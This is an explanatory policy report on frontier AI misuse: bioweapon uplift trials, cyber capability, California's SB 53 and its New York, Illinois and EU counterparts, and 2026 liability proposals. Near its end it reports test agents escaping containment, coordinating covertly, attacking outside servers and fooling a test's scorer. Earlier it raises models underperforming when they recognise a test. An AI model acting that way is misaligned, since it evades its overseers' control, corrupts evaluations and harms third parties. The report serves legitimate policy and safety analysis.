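The rule of 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. That equals the power of 2,500 chips that each just reach the 4,800 TPP limit. Operators cannot avoid the rule by spreading the work over several linked data centres. Those that already supply Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also extended its ordinary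 chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared buyers there would pass chips on.

The threshold exempts small customers, much as a concentration limit exempts gardeners, and the exporter is responsible only for what it knows. Both features keep the burden manageable for an industry whose customers mostly obey the law. But the rule is aimed at companies that want to train or run large models, not individuals who want to misuse one. According to Wiley, BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it. On that view, a foreigner who asks an American chatbot for help with a poison is not receiving an export, and export law does not apply to an American who asks the same question at home.

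## Experiments that compare AI help with web search

People who make the library argument usually assume that a frontier model gives its users little they could not get from a library or the web. Researchers have been testing this assumption since 2023. They usually give two groups the same task, one with internet access and the other with internet access and an AI model, and compare their scores. They often report the benefit of having the model, called uplift, as a ratio, so an uplift of 2 means the group with the model scored twice as high or succeeded twice as often.

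The internet group is essential because showing that a model can accurately describe a dangerous virus doesn't distinguish it from a library. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, called one MIT study of open models a cautionary tale because the study didn't compare them with web search or closed models. Search engines now show AI answers, so researchers have to block or avoid these for the internet group. In a small trial, one group may also contain more capable people by chance, so researchers give a range of plausible values around each ratio. If the range includes 1, the model may have made no difference.

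### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, fitted such comparisons into a wider framework. They wrote about open-weight models, but their six steps work for any model:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
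4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk that remains.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six of them incomplete. They also assessed two threats themselves. The added risk from open models seemed low in 2024 for attacks on software, because attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws and defenders could use AI to find and fix the same flaws. The added risk seemed higher for fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for decades, but open models let people with no skill make them of anyone they chose, and defences were weak.

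A new tool may therefore add something even when an older one can do the same job. The comparison has to include the time and skill needed to use the older tool, whether it is a chemistry book or Photoshop. But the framework is not enough to determine whether a company should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it does not include a comparison of risks and benefits, and that it leaves out unforeseen dangers.

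### The trials of 2023 and 2024

The first controlled trials mostly supported the critics of AI rules. RAND, a research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, reports that RAND's trial had 15 teams and found no significant uplift. If the models had made no difference, a gap between the two groups at least as large as the one RAND found would have appeared about 64 percent of the time.

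OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, participants with the model scored higher than those without it, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 points among students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The comparison with a library was therefore roughly fair for the models of 2023, but both trials were small enough to miss a moderate effect. Some of RAND's participants also lost time because the models refused to answer. A trial like that measures the product as sold, so it can't show how much the model could help someone who got around the refusals.

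### Plans and problems on a screen

The results changed in 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the trial behind the stronger safeguards the company switched on that May with Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. The group with Claude scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* gives the uplift as 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, a smaller model.

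Anthropic concluded that it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons, and it added filters that block a narrow class of answers. The evidence was thin even for that conclusion. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports groups of eight to ten people, few enough for one or two strong participants to move the average. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists a lower uplift for Opus 4, 1.82, based on raw scores for written protocols. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it covered, so Anthropic had still offered more evidence than they had.

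*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study, in which 57 novices worked on computer-based biology problems. Some had up to 13 hours. Ten of the novices came from fields such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a scientific background and could program. Participants with AI could use several companies' models at once.

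The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Even the low end is a large effect. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, so most of their answers were still wrong. But the problems were hard enough that on three of the four sets with an expert comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

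Everyone in the study knew which condition they were in, and a few people found some of the questions online. Neither weakness seems big enough to explain a fourfold difference. For this kind of work, a beginner now gets more help from a model than from the web.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A would-be attacker also has to make something, which is much harder to study. Earlier laboratory trials, including a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic,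 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training in safety and chatbot use, but none in biology. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group (6.6 percent) and four in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 percent in the internet group and 27 percent in the AI group. Because so few people finished, the result is compatible with anything from a large drop in success to an uplift of 2.62, and the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

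Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence against a modest one.

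### Why the answers differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such figures directly. Zhang's 4.16 is based on correct answers to difficult questions, while Hong's 1.42 is based on samples that passed a test. A person can write down the right procedure and still contaminate the sample. They also have to notice when cells look unhealthy, which is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

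Beginners also have trouble recognising bad advice. In one task the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Some people may have used the models badly, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest, so more use would not necessarily have helped.

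In one of the trial's more worrying results, more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells. The organisers had expected most people without a teacher to fail. In 2024 Anthropic had run a pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory work, which also found no uplift because everyone did surprisingly well. Critics can fairly say that the web was already enough for these tasks. That makes the model's contribution smaller, but it also means that a lack of hands-on training protects the public less than many experts had thought.

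### Experts and newer models

Organised groups and states might misuse a model, as well as beginners. A lone amateur mostly gains information but still lacks skill and equipment, whereas an organised group can use the same information. A state programme may gain little in relative terms because its staff already know so much, but a small improvement to a large programme could matter more.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts, but some trials have tested experts on written work. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult procedure with a virus. Graders looked for 18 mistakes, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average. Their protocols were significantly better than those of six people with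 only the internet, but nobody wrote a complete one.

People did not always do better with newer models. Those who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical mistakes, while users of its predecessor had averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over an extra day, which may explain the difference. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests another possibility, that a model may recognise a test and perform below its ability. If that happens often, uplift trials will underestimate the danger.

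In June, Anthropic judged that its next model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The company still thought the model fell short of the level needed to develop new kinds of weapon, but it was much less sure than it had been about earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4.

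The September tests also included a defensive exercise in which five teams planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI models. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with a plant-disease specialist from those with a general microbiologist, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. That is only their opinion, because there was no internet-only group to measure uplift against. Still, the results suggest that a model can partly replace scarce expertise when the user is a trained scientist. Reviewers also found mistakes of a factor of ten or more, which knowledgeable users tended to catch and others carried forward.

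MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the September findings, noted that Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on human testers finding the model's judgement and ideas inadequate. There are few such testers, and they disagree. Of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0.

### How much a small gain matters

A gain too small for a trial to detect can still matter if the possible harm is very large. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people a year seriously attempt a biological attack. With only the internet, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills a million people.

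- Without the model, the expected number of deaths is 20 × 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 a year.
- If the model multiplies each attacker's chance by 1.4, the figure is 2,800 a year.
- If safeguards stop the model from helping 18 of the 20, the figure is 2,080 a year.

The model adds 800 expected deaths a year, and the safeguards prevent 720 of them. Yet nobody would die in almost any given year, because the model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack only from about 0.2 percent to 0.28 percent. For a crime that kills one person, the same increase in probability would add less than one death in a thousand years. A rule for frontier models can therefore reasonably concentrate on catastrophic harm and ignore the many small ways a model might help a burglar.

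Trials can't supply most of the numbers in this calculation. Researchers can estimate a figure like the 1.4, but they don't know how many people will try, or whether a helpful model will lead more people to try. If ten extra people tried, the total would reach 4,200, and most of the increase would come from the extra attempts. Active Site also gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

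The calculation also treats skill as the only obstacle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the laboratory trial found an uplift of 5. They evidently believed, then, that other obstacles would stop many of the newly capable people. Because so much is uncertain, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises setting limits with a margin of safety.

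Better trials would narrow the uncertainty, but they are slow. Companies launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, one of its co-authors recalled in a post for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. The post proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. This approach works only if the company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it does not suit open-weight models.

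The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than 2 percent of the $100 million in computing costs at which SB 1047 would have started to cover a model. A developer that spends that much on computing would have trouble persuading a court that such testing was too expensive for reasonable care to require.

### Cyberattacks

In cybersecurity the comparison with a library is weaker, because a model can do much of the attacker's work itself. A book can teach someone to look for flaws in software, but the reader still has to find them. An experiment that measures only how much people learn would miss the work the model does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore defines dangerous cyber capability by what a model can automate, such as a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

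The better comparison is with older hacking tools and skilled people. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find software flaws automatically. Their low estimate of the risk was reasonable then but is out of date for the strongest models of 2026.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have given anyone with a credit card ways to exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic offered the model to cybersecurity firms so that they could repair the flaws first. Two months later, Mythos 5 scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on tests of such skills and far higher than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November, acknowledges that people could misuse models of this class for cyberattacks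 and explains that the company developed a separate version, called Fable, to make such capabilities more widely available.

These results show what a model can do, but the marginal risk also depends on what defenders can do with it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Anthropic tried to make that assumption true for a few months by staging its release. This would fail if another developer published the weights of an equally capable model before the repairs were finished.

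### Last year's models as the baseline

Every estimate of uplift depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. OpenAI's framework compares a model's help with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview uses 2023 tools as the baseline. Reflection AI, which published the weights of its Beam model in November, judged the model's marginal risk against Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

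That comparison is sensible because withholding Beam will protect hardly anyone if Kimi K3 is just as dangerous. But the developer of the next open model can use Beam as its baseline, and each later developer can do the same with the model before theirs. In the invented example, suppose five models appear in turn, each raising an attacker's chance of success by 20 percent over the one before. No developer would report more than a 20 percent increase, yet expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to almost 5,000.

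A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it attributes all the progress since 2021 to the new model, including help that anyone can already get from existing models. A developer might then have to guard information that every search engine displays. The test also becomes more artificial each year, because researchers have to recreate an AI-free internet that ordinary people no longer use.

Lawmakers have tried both a fixed baseline, in the first version of SB 1047, and a moving one, in the January 2025 export rule.

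A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a class of models needs safeguards, because it counts the whole increase in risk, while a current baseline is better for deciding whether a particular restriction would reduce risk. The current baseline should include a rival's model only if an attacker could get the same help from it, so it would include a downloadable model without working safeguards but not a closed model that reliably refuses.

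Neither baseline settles who should pay after an attack. If the attacker could have used any of three equally helpful models, he would still have succeeded if any one of them had been unavailable, so a simple but-for test would clear all three developers.

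## Frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and the European Union

California enacted a frontier AI law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since adopted most of its wording, while the European Union regulates the same models differently. All three states needed a definition of AI-enabled catastrophe that would not also apply to a library, and they adopted the same one.

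### "Catastrophic risk" clause by clause

The Californian law, SB 53, is about "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from a database of AI laws, a risk must meet six conditions:

1. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.
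2. It is foreseeable and material.
3. The developer's activity would materially contribute to the harm.
4. The harm would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses of over $1 billion.
5. All of this harm would come from a single incident.
6. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acts without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, or evades the control of its developer or user.

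The second condition excludes far-fetched dangers, and the third serves the same purpose as "materially enabled" in SB 1047. The law doesn't define "material" in either place, so courts may have to decide how much is enough to qualify.

The single-incident condition excludes harm that reaches the threshold only when several incidents are added together. If a model helped a thousand thieves steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no theft would come near the threshold. A fall in share prices doesn't count as a loss of property.

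The list of conduct narrows the law even more than the size of the harm does. Only the part about weapons squarely addresses enabling harm, since it covers a person who makes or releases a weapon with the model's help. The rest mostly concerns what a model does by itself. If a criminal sets an AI agent to attack a hospital's computers and leaves it to work alone, the attack could meet the condition. If he directs the attack himself using code the model wrote, it apparently does not, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. SB 1047 would have covered that attack if the model had given precise instructions for it. This gap is hard to justify, since models can now do much of an attacker's work and victims are no better off when a human supervises the attack.

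### The exclusion for public information

The law excludes three kinds of risk from the definition even if they meet all six conditions. The first is risk from lawful activity by the federal government. The second is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third is risk from a model's answers, if the public could get the information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of any size).

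The public-information exclusion was one of the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Committee staff linked the bill's definition to advice from a working group that Newsom had set up after his veto. The group had recommended asking whether models pose risks beyond those of earlier technologies, such as search engines.

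The exclusion in the final version of SB 1047 depended on what an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, while SB 53's depends on the form of the information. SB 53's exclusion probably would not apply in the example of the industrial chemist's monograph, because a tailored explanation with troubleshooting is not much like a paragraph in a monograph. The developer could argue that the book contains the same underlying fact as the model's answer, but under that reading the law's words about form would add very little.

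The wording also helps with the problem in the hydrogen bomb case, where the danger came partly from putting public facts together. If twenty papers each contain one fact and a model combines them into a working protocol, none of the papers contains the protocol in a similar form. The exclusion works less well if somebody has posted the complete protocol on an obscure website, because it would then protect the developer even though hardly anyone would have found the page. SB 1047's test handled obscure sources better, and a legislature could use both tests.

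A developer cannot use the exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot, because the source must be something other than a foundation model. It is unclear whether a web page copied from a chatbot qualifies, since the page is not a model but its contents came from one. Assembly staff raised this problem with SB 1047's wording in 2024, and SB 53 does not clearly solve it.

### From a library to a frontier model

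Read literally, the first condition excludes libraries and most other ordinary things because they are not frontier models. That will not satisfy a critic who wants the law to treat like cases alike. A fairer test is to replace "frontier model" with "product or service" and see which things the other conditions exclude.

| | SB 53 as written | The same definition for any product or service |
|---|---|---|
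| Library | Out: not a frontier model | Out: the information is public elsewhere |
| Search engine | Out, unless a frontier model writes its answers | Links are out; generated answers may be in |
| Box cutter | Out: not a frontier model | Out: none of the listed conduct |
| Small open-weight model | Out: too little computation | In, if it gives expert-level help with a weapon |
| Frontier model | In, if the risk meets the other conditions | In, on the same terms |

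A reader might someday use a library book on toxic chemistry to kill more than 50 people, and a detailed enough book arguably gives expert-level help. But the risk from any one library is rarely material, because few readers want to kill that many people and even fewer could. Other libraries and bookshops usually stock the same book, so its information is available elsewhere in the same form and falls under the exclusion. The exclusion would not protect a library that lent out the only copy of a secret weapons report, but few people would find that absurd.

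The exclusion also protects a search engine that only lists links, because the pages are already public. The committee's staff wrote that a search engine might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user in making a new one. If the search company displays a generated summary above the links, the exclusion covers the summary only to the extent that another source contains much the same information. The Munich court also distinguished Google's summaries from its links, though for different reasons.

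The exclusion is irrelevant to the box cutter, which falls outside the definition anyway because it cannot advise anyone on making a weapon, act unsupervised or evade its owner's control. It might meet the definition's other conditions. The attacks of 11 September killed far more than 50 people, and another attack with blades is foreseeable, although one could argue about whether a blade that the hijackers could easily have replaced made a material contribution.

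A company could train a small model on virology papers with 10^24 operations and publish the weights, and the law would not cover it even if it could coach a novice through making a dangerous virus. Such a model could meet every condition except the computation threshold. In the law's findings, the legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that it might then need to pass another law. Critics who complain of unequal treatment are right about this model, but the obvious remedy is to regulate it, and most critics want less regulation.

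One part of the law also covers smaller models. It protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks from any foundation model, if their employer has trained a frontier model.

Much of what a frontier model does also falls outside the definition. The shooting at Florida State University killed two people and involved none of the listed conduct, so a model's answers about the campus would not count. Expert-level help with a nerve agent could count if no public source offers it in a similar form.

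The law also covers frontier models whose weights are published. It treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so the developer has to consider what people may do with altered copies. In a letter that the committee reprinted, three business groups asked for a clear statement that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The enacted text contains no such statement. A company that alters another developer's model seems to become a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own, a much higher threshold than SB 1047's.

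### Disclosure with little liability

California's SB 53 does not forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, what safeguards they apply, how they secure unreleased weights and how they respond to incidents. With every new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from their internal use of models.

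Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The law contains a weak duty of care, because a large developer must follow a framework that it writes itself and for which the state sets no minimum standard. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said in Fortune (2026) that to comply, a company basically only has to choose a voluntary safety plan and be honest about it.

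The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, while the threshold for a catastrophic property loss is $1 billion. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers can be penalized. SB 53 gives a disaster's victims no compensation, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact, so they could still sue for negligence. The developer's published framework might help them, because a jury could compare what the developer did with what it had said it would do.

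The thresholds that keep ordinary things out of the law also exclude some serious events. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require an actual death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

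Nobody had used OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was not a case of enabling harm. But a weapons plot that the police stopped might also go unreported, because legislators had narrowed some of the incident categories to actual harm. They did so as part of the same concessions that produced the public-information exclusion. Two weeks after the hearing, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of SB 53, which it had once opposed.

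### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the first version of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It then replaced the text with one much closer to SB 53. The amended act has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same exclusion for public information, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

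Some of New York's rules are stricter than California's. A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act creates no right for victims to sue over a violation. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else is responsible for the harm, so a developer sued under other law could still blame the person who misused its model.

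Illinois has also enacted this definition. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the limits of 50 people and $1 billion, the list of conduct and the exclusions almost word for word. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a safety framework starts a year later.

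From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must receive unredacted versions of its published documents. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. An audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework but doesn't strengthen a weak one, because the auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own commitments.

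*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. None of the three legislatures needed to exempt libraries by name. New York exempts universities, but only for their academic research on AI.

### The European Union's method

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and adds further duties for those with "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because many people use the model or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act does not define a catastrophe by numbers of deaths or amounts of damage.

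The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. By that estimate, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

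The developer must notify the European Commission and can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The California committee quoted a passage in which Newsom's working group listed some of the factors the Commission may consider, including the size of the training data, test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold.

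The EU's AI Act requires a developer whose model has systemic risk to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties go further than those in California's SB 53, because a developer cannot meet them merely by describing what it has chosen to do.

A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. Its chapter on safety names four risks that signatories must always assess:

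- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The Code describes the risks from weapons and cyberattacks partly by how much a model lowers the barriers for attackers, which is a form of marginal risk. The Code also covers cyberattacks that a human directs with a model's help, which the American definition seems to omit.

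Libraries and box cutters fall outside the EU AI Act because they are not AI models. Even if the Act covered other things, a systemic risk would have to be specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, and the dangers of an ordinary library existed long before those models. The EU therefore has less need for an exclusion like SB 53's, but its approach gives developers a less precise rule and officials more room to disagree with them.

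The duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are penalties for breaking the Act's rules, and none of the money goes to victims.

### Computation as a test of danger

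Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small models might be just as dangerous as large ones, also applies to SB 53. The business groups that wrote to the California committee repeated it, giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. The committee's staff expected the problem to grow because, as training becomes more efficient, it may take less computation to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. A fixed computation threshold would then miss a growing number of dangerous models.

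Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only selects which models to examine. If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer publishes an assessment explaining why and keeps selling it. A company can also estimate the computation before it begins training, but it learns how dangerous a model is only by testing it. A law that applied only to dangerous models would first require everyone to test for danger, including the small developers that legislators wanted to spare.

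This answers the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models, since the result of a mistake is some testing and paperwork. It does not address dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to examine. California's main safeguard is a yearly review of the definitions by its Department of Technology, whose first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend criteria based on what models can do, but the legislature would have to enact them. The European Commission can act on a single model without waiting for a new law.

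The $500 million revenue threshold is harder to defend, because revenue does not measure what a model can do. A new company with billions from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most powerful models without having to publish a safety framework. Newsom's working group had warned that thresholds based on a developer's size might miss important companies. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford lawyers and auditors, so it would be easier to justify using it to give poorer companies longer deadlines or simpler forms. But low revenue is a poor reason to exempt a company from checking whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

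## Proposals of 2026 to hold AI developers liable for catastrophes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Within three months, an advocacy group and members of both parties in Congress had published proposals to make developers pay for harm their models cause. An Illinois bill from earlier in the year would instead protect developers from many such claims.

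### An attack that nobody ordered

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test how well they could hack. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. They then attacked outside services, including Hugging Face and a customer's program running on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

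The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that 700 of the 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The researchers also found that the agents could already produce the answers to a test and spent most of their effort fooling its automatic scorer. Most early accounts had treated the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data, and did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

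By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data from US government websites (CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) reports that the incidents involved the education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that OpenAI had not known about them at the time.

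No outside user chose the attack on Hugging Face, so there was no criminal customer to punish and nobody whose deliberate act could break the chain of causation between OpenAI and the damage. The comparison with box cutters assumes that a model does nothing until somebody uses it, so that the law can punish the person who chose the harm and leave the supplier alone. A wild animal that escapes its cage is a closer comparison, and its keeper is strictly liable.

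Critics of AI liability can accept this and keep most of their argument. A developer could be responsible for what its agents do unprompted without being responsible for a customer who asks about poisons. The July attack is not evidence that a model helps a poisoner more than a library does. Some cases fall in between, such as when a user gives an agent a harmless goal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it.

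Existing law may not cover all these cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent. One of OpenAI's agents had described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". If a human hacker had written that, it would be good evidence of intent, but a court cannot convict an agent, and nobody at OpenAI had intended the attack. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability for frontier models, warned that agents might do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody would be liable.

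Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more hopeful about civil law. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that consumer protection law and state tort law could be used to hold AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Negligence does not require intent, and OpenAI has admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

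The Trump administration also prefers existing law to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks support making developers financially responsible for the safety of their products. So by the autumn of 2026, some prominent opponents of AI regulation had accepted that developers should sometimes pay for harm. But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that the law on enabling harm was still unsettled, including whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility.

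### The ARCH Act

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the attack, the Future of Life Institute published Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill that any state legislature can adopt. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis (2026) wants to extend the strict liability that governs other extremely hazardous activities to the most powerful AI systems. Under the bill, a frontier developer would pay for all catastrophic harm that its model caused, however careful the developer had been.

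The Future of Life Institute (2026) gives two main reasons for holding developers liable. Victims have little chance of proving negligence because they cannot see how a company designed, trained and tested its model. Developers also use contracts to pass liability on to smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. The ARCH Act would void such contracts and exempt companies that merely host, resell or build on a model. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them, and that developer could then seek a share from the others.

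Any of these outcomes would count as catastrophic harm:

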